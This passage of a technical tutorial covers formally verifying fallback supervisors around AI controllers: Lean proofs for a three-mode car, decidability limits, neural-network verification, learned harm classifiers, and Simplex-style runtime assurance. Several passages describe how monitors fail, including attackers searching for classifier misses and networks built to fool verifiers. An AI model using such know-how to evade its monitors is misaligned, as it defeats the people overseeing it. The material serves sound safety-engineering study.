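The counter property, that t is at most 5 while the car is in Stopping, is harder to prove. The induction hypothesis gives t ≤ 5 for the current state, but the proof needs t + 1 ≤ 5 after a braking step. A state in Stopping with t = 5 and v = 10 has the property, but the next state, with t = 6 and v = 8, does not. The system can never reach the first of these states, but the induction hypothesis doesn't rule it out. Z3 avoided the same problem by checking six consecutive states. In Lean, the usual solution is to strengthen the property until every step preserves it.

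The condition v + 2t ≤ 10 from the Z3 version would do. Counted in steps, it means that the steps already taken plus the braking steps still needed, v/2 rounded up, never exceed 5:

t + ⌈v/2⌉ ≤ 5

In this form, every braking step leaves the sum unchanged, even one from speed 1. The problematic state with t = 5 and v = 10 is now excluded because its sum is 10. When the car enters Stopping, t is 0, and the sum is at most 5 only if v is at most 10. The invariant must therefore also include v ≤ 10 in every mode.

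```lean
theorem budget (s : State) (h : Reachable s) :
    s.v ≤ 10 ∧ (s.mode = .stopping → s.t + (s.v + 1) / 2 ≤ 5) := by
  induction h with
  | start => simp
  | next s fault pick _ ih =>
    obtain ⟨m, v, t⟩ := s
    cases m <;> cases v <;> cases fault <;> simp [step] at ih ⊢ <;> omega
```

Division on `Nat` rounds down, so `(v + 1) / 2` is v/2 rounded up. `ih` is the induction hypothesis, the assumption that s satisfies the invariant, which the proof needs this time. After `simp` applies the right row, only inequalities remain, and the tactic `omega` proves them. As before, t ≤ 5 follows immediately.

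A stronger statement can be easier to prove by induction, because the step case assumes the statement and so has more to work with. The hard part is finding such a statement. Formal, a property checker built on Lean, automates some of the search. When an invariant is not inductive by itself, Formal generates candidate invariants to add to it, and Lean must then prove them all together. A wrong candidate wastes time but cannot lead to a false result.

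### A number that falls until the car stops

A ranking function proves progress without any counter in the car. It attaches a whole number to each state in such a way that the number falls at every step. A whole number cannot fall forever, so the process must end, and the starting value limits how long it can take. For the car, the number is 0 in Stopped and ⌈v/2⌉ + 1 in Stopping. The extra 1 accounts for the final step from Stopping at speed 0 to Stopped. From speed 10 it falls like this:

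| Mode | Stopping | Stopping | Stopping | Stopping | Stopping | Stopping | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking function | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To state the promise in Lean, an engineer first has to define what "stops within n steps" means.

```lean
def StopsWithin : Nat → State → Prop
  | 0,     s => s.mode = .stopped
  | n + 1, s => ∀ fault pick, StopsWithin n (step s fault pick)

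theorem stays_stopped (n : Nat) :
    ∀ v t : Nat, StopsWithin n ⟨.stopped, v, t⟩ := by
  induction n with
  | zero => intro v t; exact rfl
  | succ n ih => intro v t fault pick; exact ih 0 0

theorem stopping_stops (n : Nat) : ∀ v t : Nat,
    (v + 1) / 2 + 1 ≤ n → StopsWithin n ⟨.stopping, v, t⟩ := by
  induction n with
  | zero => intro v t h; omega
  | succ n ih =>
    intro v t h fault pick
    cases v with
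    | zero => exact stays_stopped n 0 0
    | succ v => exact ih (v + 1 - 2) (t + 1) (by omega)

theorem seven_steps (v t pick : Nat) (h : Reachable ⟨.nominal, v, t⟩) :
    StopsWithin 6 (step ⟨.nominal, v, t⟩ true pick) := by
  have hv : v ≤ 10 := (budget _ h).1
  exact stopping_stops 6 v 0 (by omega)
```

A state stops within 0 steps if it is already in Stopped, and within n + 1 steps if every possible next state stops within n. The symbol ∀ ("for all") ranges over both fault signals and every request the AI could make. Strictly, the definition requires the car to be in Stopped after exactly n steps, but a car that stops earlier will still be in Stopped at step n, because the first theorem shows that Stopped is permanent.

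The theorem `stopping_stops` contains the ranking argument, a proof by induction on n that the car stops within n steps if the ranking function is at most n. For n = 0 the assumption is impossible, because the ranking function is at least 1 in Stopping. For n + 1, if the speed is 0, the next state is in Stopped. If the speed is higher, the car brakes, and `by omega` proves that the ranking function of the new state is at most n. By the induction hypothesis, the car then stops within n more steps. Finally, `seven_steps` proves that the car stops within seven steps when it reads a fault in any reachable Nominal state. The invariant `budget` limits the speed to 10, so the ranking function is at most 6, and reading the fault takes one more step.

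No ranking function exists for the car with the recovery rule, because a flickering signal can return the car to an earlier state, where the function's value would have to be smaller than itself. Repeating the proof for this car fails at the case where the signal clears. The car is then back in Nominal, and the proof would have to show that a car in Nominal stops within n steps whatever its monitor reports.

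### Any top speed and any braking step

The argument does not depend on the numbers 10 and 2. Suppose `step`, `StopsWithin` and `stays_stopped` take two more arguments, a top speed `top` and a braking step `b`, which replace 10 and 2 in the rules. The ranking argument then becomes:

```lean
theorem stops_general (top b n : Nat) : ∀ v t : Nat,
    v ≤ n * b → StopsWithin top b (n + 1) ⟨.stopping, v, t⟩ := by
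  induction n with
  | zero =>
    intro v t h fault pick
    cases v with
    | zero => exact stays_stopped top b 0 0 0
    | succ v => omega
  | succ n ih =>
    intro v t h fault pick
    have e : (n + 1) * b = n * b + b := Nat.succ_mul n b
    cases v with
    | zero => exact stays_stopped top b (n + 1) 0 0
    | succ v => exact ih (v + 1 - b) (t + 1) (by omega)
```

If n braking steps are enough to bring the car's speed to zero, the car reaches Stopped within n + 1 steps of entering Stopping, or within n + 2 counting the step that reads the fault. With a top speed of 10 and a braking step of 2, n is 5, so the car reaches Stopped within 7 steps by the second count. If worn brakes remove only 1 per step, n is 10 and the car needs up to 12 steps. With a top speed of 130 and a braking step of 7, n is 19 and the car needs up to 21 steps.

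The theorem doesn't require b to be above 0. If b is 0, then n × b is 0 for every n, so the theorem applies only to a car that is already at rest. Adding the condition b > 0 ensures that for every speed, some n is large enough for the theorem to apply.

Z3 could check each of these cars separately by unrolling 7, 12 or 21 steps. If the top speed and the braking step are unknowns, there is no fixed number of steps to unroll. An engineer could give Z3 the induction step with n and b as variables, but n × b is a product of two unknowns. No algorithm can decide every integer formula with such products, so Z3 may return `unknown`. In the Lean proof, the line that begins `have e` supplies the one fact about multiplication the argument needs, and `omega` handles the rest as ordinary addition.

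The theorem still assumes that b stays the same throughout the stop. If the car crosses a patch of ice, a different theorem is needed, for instance one in which b is the smallest reduction in speed from any braking step. Proving that the car stops under continuous motion requires further mathematics.

### What Lean can prove by itself

These proofs relied mostly on general-purpose tactics. The simplest, `decide`, evaluates statements that a computation can settle. It could confirm the bound on the ranking function by trying all 11 speeds, but not for an arbitrary top speed. The tactic `omega` handles addition, subtraction, comparison, and multiplication or division by fixed numbers. According to the Lean community's *Automation* page, `omega` is not yet a full decision procedure, so its failure does not show that a statement is false.

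The tactic `grind` uses techniques from SMT solvers. The Lean Language Reference's *The grind tactic* compares it to a shared whiteboard, where several engines add the facts they derive and use each other's until they reach a contradiction with the negated goal. `grind` is unsuitable for puzzles that require thousands or millions of case splits. For those, and for questions about individual bits, Lean has `bv_decide`, which would suit a controller whose 32-bit counter can overflow. It passes the problem to an external SAT solver, which returns a certificate that Lean checks.

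Of these tactics, `bv_decide` requires trust in more than the kernel, because compiled code checks the certificate. The tactic `native_decide` relies on compiled code even more. It compiles a computation, runs it and accepts the answer, whereas `decide` has the kernel evaluate the computation. This can save a lot of time on a large table of states, but it adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to be valid. Library authors can also tell the compiler to replace a function with a faster version, and users must then trust each replacement too. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objected that users were in effect trusting an unlimited set of extensions to the compiler.

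### Gaps that an axiom report exposes

People often leave gaps in long proofs to fill later. In Lean, they write `sorry`, which can stand in for any proof. If an engineer writes `sorry` in place of the proof of `stays_stopped`, Lean warns about that theorem but still displays its usual double check mark beside `seven_steps`, because the proof of `seven_steps` is correct if `stays_stopped` is true.

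The command `#print axioms seven_steps` reveals the gap. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and the command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how to read the list:

- `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` are standard axioms of Lean's logic and are harmless.
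- `sorryAx` means that the theorem or something it depends on is unfinished.
- An axiom generated by `native_decide` or `bv_decide` means that the proof relies on compiled code. Until early 2026 a single general axiom covered all such computations. As Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced, each computation now gets an axiom of its own, so a reviewer can see which results depend on the compiler.
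- Any other name is an axiom that somebody added.

Added axioms are dangerous because a false one can be used to prove any statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* derives 2 = 5 from one. In a proof about the car, an engineer might want to record that the AI never requests a speed above 10 and write `axiom limit : ∀ pick : Nat, pick ≤ 10`. This axiom is false because it applies to every natural number, not just the speeds the AI requests. Lean has no general way to test axioms, so it accepts this one, and the engineer can then prove both that the car stops in one step and that it never stops. The axiom report would at least list `limit`.

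The axiom report does not reveal contradictory assumptions in a theorem's statement, so a vacuous proof can have a clean report. As with Z3, the engineer has to show that at least one realistic state satisfies all the assumptions.

A statement can also mean something other than what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0. People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true for a trivial reason is worse for a safety case, because it can still be proved. An engineer who wants to show that the car stops short of an obstacle might write `0 ≤ gap - distance`, with both quantities in `Nat`. Since subtraction on `Nat` gives 0 when the result would be negative,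 this is true even if the obstacle is 5 units away and the car needs 30 to stop. The correct statement is `distance ≤ gap`.

### What each tool asks of its user

For the original car, Z3 is much less work. The Lean version is about twice as long, and somebody had to discover the invariant and the ranking function. Changing a rule usually adds one line to the Z3 script, but may require a new idea for the Lean proof. AI agents increasingly supply these ideas. *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that designed a protocol for keeping copies of a database consistent and wrote Lean proofs of its safety, though not of its progress, in about a day.

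Z3 is also more helpful than Lean when a rule is wrong. For the recovery rule, it returned a counterexample that showed a flickering signal step by step. In Lean, the engineer sees a goal that the tactics could not prove and has to find out whether the rule is wrong, the invariant is too weak, or `omega` missed something. Lean tactics can also return misleading counterexamples. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) shows `bv_decide` reporting a spurious counterexample to a true statement because the tactic had treated two equal expressions as unrelated. Formal narrows the gap between Z3 and Lean by exploring a state machine's reachable states up to a chosen depth and reporting any violation with a shortest sequence of actions that leads to it, while Lean attempts the proof for all depths.

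Lean takes more work than Z3, but it can prove results for cars of every top speed and has a much smaller trusted base. Relying on Z3's `unsat` means trusting a large and heavily optimised solver. Lean is large too, but de Moura told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that users need to trust only the kernel. Kernels can also have bugs, as several discoveries in 2026 showed, so it helps that users can export a proof and run it through other checkers, two of which have themselves been the subject of verification. The Lean Kernel Arena runs the available checkers on valid and deliberately invalid proofs and ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept.

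The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator for checking someone else's proof, including one that an AI wrote and nobody reviewed. The reviewer writes the statement to be proved in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, runs one or more checkers on it and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The reviewer still has to make sure that the statement says what they intended.

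### Letting a solver search and Lean check

An engineer can use both tools. A sensible order is to run the rules through Z3 first, fix the problems its counterexamples expose, and begin a Lean proof only when Z3 finds no more violations. This helps avoid spending a week trying to prove a false statement. The solver's work can also become part of the Lean proof, because some SMT solvers can write out the reasoning behind an `unsat` answer for a second program to check.

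*Lean-SMT* (2025) describes a tactic that does this with cvc5, another SMT solver. The tactic passes a Lean goal to cvc5, which returns a proof if it finds the negated goal unsatisfiable. Lean-SMT then translates each step of the proof into Lean and submits the result to the kernel. It covers around 200 of cvc5's proof rules, or about 30 percent, which its developers chose because they are enough for the most common goals. If it cannot translate a step, it leaves that step for the user to prove.

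Having Lean's kernel check the rebuilt proof removes one weakness of a bare `unsat`, which gives the engineer no proof to replay. If the solver has a bug, or the tactic translates the Lean goal into the wrong formula, the rebuilt proof does not prove the original goal and the kernel rejects it. The check covers only the goal as written in Lean, not whether `step` matches the software in the car. Because Lean is also a programming language, an engineer could compile `step` and run it as the controller. This would remove the translation from rules to code, but the engineer would then have to trust the compiler.

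## Which properties can be proved, and at what cost

Z3 settled the seven-step promise for one car automatically, but covering every top speed and braking step took a hand-built Lean proof, because the two statements use different kinds of arithmetic. Some kinds of question are decidable, meaning that one algorithm can answer every question of that kind correctly in finite time. For other kinds, mathematicians have proved that no such algorithm exists. A designer who knows which kinds of arithmetic are decidable can often write a fallback rule that uses only those.

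### Finite tables and state machines

A rule table with finitely many inputs is the easiest to prove because a computer can in principle try them all. For example, an AI system may propose sending a feverish infant home, and a rule can block the proposal if the infant is at high risk. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer* includes a proof about such rules, which come from a 2021 American Academy of Pediatrics guideline. The guideline covers ages from 8 to 60 days and uses five yes-or-no findings, such as a high temperature, which makes 53 × 32 = 1,696 cases. Z3 proved that the rules never allow an infant with a high-risk finding to be sent home. When the researchers left out one criterion, a high count of certain white blood cells, Z3 found a counterexample, a 22-day-old with a high count whom the rules allowed to go home.

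Each additional yes-or-no input to a rule table doubles the number of cases. Searching the table for a violation is NP-complete. A proposed violation is quick to check, but every known algorithm for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Handwritten rule tables rarely come close to that worst case.

A rule with memory is harder to verify, because the engineer also has to know which states the system can reach. For example, a rule might stop the car once 5 of its 20 sensors have failed. The sensors alone have 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of working and failed, and each added sensor doubles that number. Engineers call this state explosion. For a machine described by variables and rules, deciding whether it can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete. Such problems can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but computer scientists believe they are harder than NP-complete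 ones.

The usual remedy is to leave out detail. If all sensors behave alike and the rule depends only on how many have failed, a count from 0 to 20 can replace the million combinations. An inductive invariant avoids the search, since a solver checks it one step at a time without listing the reachable states.

### Thresholds, doses and timers

A drug pump might refuse an AI's proposed dose if it would bring the day's total above 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Dose and weight can take infinitely many values, but the rule is linear, meaning it only adds quantities, multiplies them by fixed numbers and compares the results. For real numbers, algorithms can solve a plain list of linear inequalities efficiently. Adding "or" and "if" brings back the Boolean search, so the full problem is NP-complete. With whole numbers, even the plain list is NP-complete, because solutions between two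 integers do not count. Both versions are still decidable, and SMT solvers handle them routinely. The clinical study used only yes-or-no values, ordered categories and bounded integers. Real-valued doses would make its problems larger, but they would still be decidable. The method cannot handle free text.

Timers add continuous time. A rule might require the car to brake if the AI has not answered within 200 milliseconds. Engineers describe such rules with timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. All clocks run at the same speed, and the rules can reset them and compare them with whole numbers. In the early 1990s, Rajeev Alur and David Dill showed that the infinitely many possible clock readings fall into finitely many groups. Only three facts affect what can happen next: the whole part of each reading up to the largest limit in the rules, whether each clock is exactly on a whole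 number, and the order in which the clocks will reach their next whole number. Reachability is therefore decidable, and again PSPACE-complete, though the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of clocks.

This result depends on clocks that never pause. A rule that limits a car to ten minutes of degraded driving a day in total needs a stopwatch, a clock that can pause between episodes, and reachability with stopwatches is undecidable in general. A designer can avoid this by counting whole ticks up to a fixed maximum, so that the rule is a finite-state machine again.

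### Multiplying two unknowns

A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so it stops within a gap g if v² ≤ 2bg. This condition multiplies unknowns together, so it is nonlinear. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can still decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison, "for all" and "there is". The algorithm eliminates variables one at a time. For example, it turns "v² ≤ 2bg for every speed v from 0 to V" into "V² ≤ 2bg", which gives the designer a requirement for the brakes.

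The worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about 4 billion for n = 5 and about 18 billion billion for n = 6. Engineers therefore use few variables in each query. Steering also involves sines and cosines, which make the general problem undecidable, so engineers replace them with polynomial upper and lower bounds.

Products of unknown whole numbers are harder to handle. For example, a fallback rule might try to reach a remote operator n times, waiting w milliseconds each time, before a deadline. If n and w are both unknown, the rule contains the product n × w. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, because such equations can encode the run of any computer program, which equations over the real numbers cannot do. An engineer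 can fix one of the two numbers, limit both to sizes that fit in a machine, or supply the missing fact about multiplication by hand, as the Lean proof for arbitrary brakes did.

### Loops and Rice's theorem

A rule that retries "until the operator answers" contains a loop without a limit, and questions about the behavior of arbitrary programs with such loops are undecidable. Rice's theorem (1951) gives the general result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a property that some programs have and others lack.

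No checker can decide, for every controller program, whether it ever releases the brakes after a fault. For any program P, we could write a controller that responds to a fault by holding the brakes, running P, and releasing the brakes if P finishes. A checker that worked on every controller would therefore tell us whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every P.

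This argument does not apply to a finite rule table, because a table with 33 states cannot encode an arbitrary program P. Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, so engineers can still prove a property of a particular one. To do so, they limit the number of retries or find a ranking function for its loop.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use Rice's theorem to argue that no verifier can decide whether an arbitrary AI system always behaves as intended. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes that the theorem settles such questions in general. Melo and colleagues' constructive results matter more for fallback rules. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, but an agent that calls it in a loop may not unless a step counter limits the loop.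 They also propose a fallback rule that passes each output to a judge function and substitutes an approved default if the output fails. The combined system's output then always passes the judge, whatever the network does, but defining the judge is hard.

### Continuous motion between decisions

The three-mode car changes speed in jumps, whereas a real car keeps moving between its controller's decisions. Engineers call a formal model that mixes continuous motion with switching rules a hybrid system. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe AI for CPS*, give a small example in which a car at position p and speed v approaches an obstacle at position o. Its controller can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and a disturbance, such as a slope, adds at most d to the acceleration. The controller makes a decision at least every T seconds. It may accelerate only if the car would still have room to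 brake T seconds later:

o − p > vT + (A + d)T²/2 + (v + (A + d)T)² / (2(B − d))

For example, let v be 20 metres per second, A = 2, B = 6, d = 1 and T = 0.5. The car needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes at once, but it may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 56.6 metres away.

Proving safety for arbitrary hybrid systems is undecidable, so somebody has to find a condition like this one. Fulton and Platzer then prove it, partly by hand and partly automatically, in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for hybrid systems.

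The main alternative is to compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the system can reach and usually some that it cannot. If the set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the system may not be able to reach the unsafe state. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) therefore does not treat a failed certification alone as evidence that a controller is unsafe.

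The programs that compute these sets are complicated and can give wrong results, so Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, built a checker for those results in Lean. For each short time step, the external program supplies a polynomial that approximates the motion, with an error band around it. The checker applies the equation of motion to every curve inside the band and confirms that the resulting curves also lie inside it. If they do, the true motion must lie inside it too. For example, for the equation x′ = x² with any starting value z from 1 to 1.25, the polynomial z + z²t with a band of ±0.125 passes over the first eighth of a time unit, because the resulting errors lie between about −0.047 and 0.082.

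Qian and Platzer extracted 17 certificates from three programs. The checker accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow\* and JuliaReach. The rejections led Qian and Platzer to real errors in both programs, although a rejected certificate does not by itself show that the computed set is wrong. In one test, Flow\* reported "SAFE" for a system that exceeds its limit by less than a ten-millionth. An excess that small would hardly matter on a road, but it makes the "SAFE" result false, because that result covers every possible motion. Checking each accepted certificate took between 16 seconds and half an hour. The method covers polynomial equations over a limited time, without switching between modes, and it relies on `native_decide`, so Lean's compiler must also be trusted.

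| What the rule contains | General result | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many inputs, no memory | Decidable, NP-complete | Give the whole table to a solver |
| Finitely many states | Decidable, PSPACE-complete | Leave out detail or find an invariant |
| Linear limits on quantities | Decidable, NP-complete | Use an SMT solver |
| Clocks that never pause | Decidable, PSPACE-complete | Use few clocks or count ticks |
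| Products of real numbers | Decidable, doubly exponential | Keep variables few |
| Products of whole numbers | Undecidable | Fix a factor, limit sizes or prove by hand |
| Loops without a limit | Undecidable | Limit them or find a ranking function |
| Continuous motion with switching | Undecidable | Find an invariant or over-approximate |

### What a promise to stop takes for granted

Even for a finite machine, a progress property depends on the machine's surroundings. The seven-step proof counts steps of the fallback rule and assumes that those steps take place and that each braking step slows the car.

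Suppose the AI planner and the fallback rule share one processor, and a scheduler runs one of them at each tick. The planner always has work to do, and the scheduler gives it priority. The car has read a fault at speed 10 and entered Stopping, where the planner's requests have no effect. If the scheduler now picks the planner at every tick, the fallback rule never runs and the car stays in Stopping at speed 10 forever, even though the rule is correct and the safety property still holds.

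Computer scientists exclude such schedules by assuming fairness. Under weak fairness, a task that stays ready to run eventually runs, which is enough to prove that this car eventually stops. If the fallback also needed a data connection that the planner kept taking and releasing, it would be ready only now and then, and weak fairness would let the scheduler pass it over each time. The proof would then need strong fairness, under which a task that becomes ready again and again eventually runs. Neither assumption sets a deadline, so to prove one the engineer has to assume a limit, for instance that the fallback runs at least once in any three ticks. Seven steps then take at most 21 ticks.

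Once the model includes a car's position, proving safety depends on similar assumptions. Fulton and Platzer's proof requires the brakes to be stronger than any disturbance (B > d) and the controller to run at least every T seconds. Engineers have to support these assumptions with brake tests and timing measurements. They can also check them while the car drives, using monitors that compare the observed motion with the formal model. Fulton and Platzer describe such monitors, which are generated together with a proof of their correctness. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing assumptions about sensors and response times into explicit contracts between components. A component whose assumptions fail should then report "unknown", which a fallback rule can treat as a fault.

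### Why the AI component usually stays outside the proof

None of these proofs covers what the AI computes. Many neural networks consist of units that each compute a weighted sum and replace a negative result with 0, an operation called ReLU. If we know which units output 0, the network is a linear function, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and nonzero outputs. "Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" (2017) proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

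Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the methods current verifiers use. The simplest method computes an interval that is certain to contain each unit's value, but the intervals widen quickly. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, then x + y and x − y each lie between −2 and 2. Adding those two intervals gives −4 to 4, although the sum is 2x and lies between −2 and 2. Better methods track how each value depends on the inputs. If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the problem into one case where a unit outputs 0 and one where it does not, and repeat this until it has an answer or runs out of time.

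An annual competition in neural network verification shows how far these methods have come. Checking a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks originally took from seconds to days per property, and the 2026 competition allowed under two minutes. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The vision benchmark included transformers, the type of network behind language models, but only reduced versions with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. Many of the properties are also narrow, such as that an image keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range.

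Even with about 17 minutes per question, the winning verifier timed out on 5 percent of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, and on 14 percent of those about the hardest classifier. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The organisers say a longer-term goal is to require checkable proofs from the tools.

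A correct proof may also fail to cover the network as it runs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of a computer's arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

Language models are also hard to verify because they have so many possible inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 pieces, so verification is practical only for inputs with a compact formal description. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved that, for an idealised class of transformers, it is undecidable whether any input produces a given kind of output. The question becomes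 decidable with the fixed-width numbers real computers use, but answering it can still take exponential time or worse.

### When the monitor is a learned classifier

A monitor that looks for harmful text usually has to be a neural network itself, and "harmful" has no agreed formal definition to use as a specification. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to define it by example. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic text. Each converts a text into a long list of numbers, and its last layer computes a score from them. They drew boxes around the lists from 10,000 harmful texts and checked whether the last layer would flag every point in each box. The proof itself is easy, because checking the worst corner of a box is enough to verify the whole box.

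All three classifiers failed, whichever way the researchers drew the boxes. But nobody can turn a failing point back into text, so it is unclear whether any real message would get past the classifiers at those points. A pass would also have meant little, because for the largest classifier, a single box contained only 23 percent of the harmful texts held back for testing.

Engineers can prove how the system responds to an alarm. The seven-step proof allows any sequence of fault signals, so it holds for any monitor, learned or simple. Engineers can also prove that the system is fail-closed, meaning that it treats a crashed or late classifier as an alarm. Neither proof limits how often the classifier fails to raise an alarm when it should.

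That rate has to be measured. If a classifier catches all of 3,000 harmful test cases, a tester can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000. This holds only if the test cases are a random sample of the harmful cases the classifier will receive, and an attacker who searches for misses breaks that condition. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly puts an upper bound on the probability of rare unsafe outputs from the language model itself, instead of trying to prove that none exist.

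A single guarantee can combine proof and measurement. If the monitor misses at most the first m readings of a lasting fault, the three-mode car is in Stopped within m + 7 steps of the fault's start. The 7 comes from the proof, but m and the probability that the monitor misses more than m readings have to come from tests.

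## Verified fallback supervisors in vehicles and aircraft

A moving vehicle has to start braking early enough to stop before it hits something. In the Simplex architecture, a switch hands control from an unverified primary controller to a simple verified backup. The engineer therefore has to prove that the backup is safe in every state where it may take over, and that the switch always hands over control in time.

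### Why the switch has to act early

Suppose the original three-mode car is heading for a fixed obstacle at distance g, and at each step it moves a distance equal to its new speed. If it reads a fault at speed v, it covers D(v) = v + (v − 2) + (v − 4) + … before it stops. That is 30 units from speed 10, 12 from speed 6 and 2 from speed 2. The argument uses three sets of states:

- The safe set contains the states in which no collision has happened, here g ≥ 0.
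- The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can still prevent a collision, here g ≥ D(v).
- The trigger set contains the states in which the switch hands control to the fallback.

The designer can choose only the trigger set. A switch that waited for the edge of the safe set would act at the moment of impact, and one that waited for the edge of the recoverable set would also act too late. At speed 10 with a gap of 30, the car is still recoverable, so the second switch leaves the AI in control. If the AI picks speed 10 again, the gap shrinks to 20 while the car still needs 30 units to stop. The monitor in the earlier distance-sensor example has this defect because it signals a fault only when the gap is less than three times the speed.

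The trigger set must therefore include every state from which one more step by the AI could make the car unrecoverable. The AI may pick speed 10 at any time, which uses up 10 units and leaves the car needing another 30 to stop, so the switch must act whenever g is below 40. The safety proof is a short induction. While the AI is in control, g is at least 40, so any speed it picks leads to a recoverable state. When g falls below 40, the fallback takes over in a recoverable state and stops the car in time.

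This trigger is safe but more cautious than necessary. If a car moves towards a parking space at speed 2, the fallback takes over 39 units away, although the car needs only 2 units to stop. A finer switch allows the AI's requested speed u if g ≥ u + D(u). The car may then drive at speed 2 until the gap is less than 4, and at speed 6 until it is less than 18. Fulton and Platzer's condition for when a car may accelerate applies the same idea to continuous motion.

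For a real vehicle, engineers must work out these sets in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that standard methods can construct a backup controller and a switch if the vehicle's equations of motion and limits are linear. They know of no direct method for nonlinear systems, and they see this as an obstacle to wider use of Simplex.

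### Checking the backup plan while the vehicle moves

Mehmood and colleagues propose an alternative, Black-Box Simplex, that needs no advance proof of the backup controller. At each step the primary controller outputs a command. The backup controller, which may itself be a neural network, extends that command into a plan, such as "do this, then brake to a stop". A decision module checks that the whole plan is safe and that repeating its last command forever would also be safe. If so, the module stores the plan and carries out the first command. Otherwise it continues with the plan it stored earlier.

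The table shows this for a car that can slow down by 2 at each step. To keep the sums short, the example leaves out a separate step for reading a fault before the car starts braking. The AI requests speed 10 three times, and each time the backup controller proposes braking to a stop after the requested step.

| Gap | AI requests | Plan would cover | Decision | Speed driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
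| 35 | 10 | 30 | accept | 10 |
| 25 | 10 | 30 | reject | 8 |
| 17 | 10 | 30 | reject | 6 |
| 11 | 4 | 6 | accept | 4 |

In the second and third rows, the car follows the rest of the stored plan from the first row. It would do the same if the backup controller crashed or produced nonsense, or if the check took too long and the decision module abandoned it.

Mehmood and colleagues prove safety by induction, using the invariant that the stored plan is permanently safe from the current state. The invariant holds at the start if the vehicle begins with such a plan, and each step preserves it because the decision module replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan. The proof makes no assumption about either controller, but it requires the decision module to accept only safe plans.

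A decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, even though the vehicle would never do its job. A second theorem gives conditions under which the primary controller keeps control throughout. Each of its commands must leave the vehicle in a recoverable state, the backup controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan. Neither theorem guarantees that the vehicle will eventually stop. It keeps driving as long as the primary controller issues acceptable commands, so a designer who wants a fault to end the journey needs a further rule.

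It is harder to choose a final command for aircraft, because most cannot stop in the air. A drone might fly to the nearest emergency landing site. For a group of fast aeroplanes, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in circles that do not intersect while people decide what to do. In one of their case studies, 15 simulated F-16s have to cross a circle. When neural networks steer the aircraft directly, two of them collide. With Black-Box Simplex around the same networks, all the aircraft cross while keeping 1,500 feet apart, in a manoeuvre that resembles traffic on a roundabout.

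The check needs an accurate formal model of the aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider this a heavy burden, since conventional control design needs one too. But the software that performs the check must also be trusted, and it has to finish within each control step. When disturbances such as wind matter, it has to compute every state the aircraft might reach. Qian and Platzer found errors in two programs that do such computations offline, so part of the difficulty has moved from the backup controller to the checker.

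### A safe stop supervisor for a research vehicle

Researchers at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm applied formal verification to the fallback rules of a full-size vehicle. *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* (Krook, Svensson and colleagues, 2019) describes the vehicle, a custom-built electric car that drives itself from one parking lot to another over a road network. A supervisor program decides which planner the car uses.

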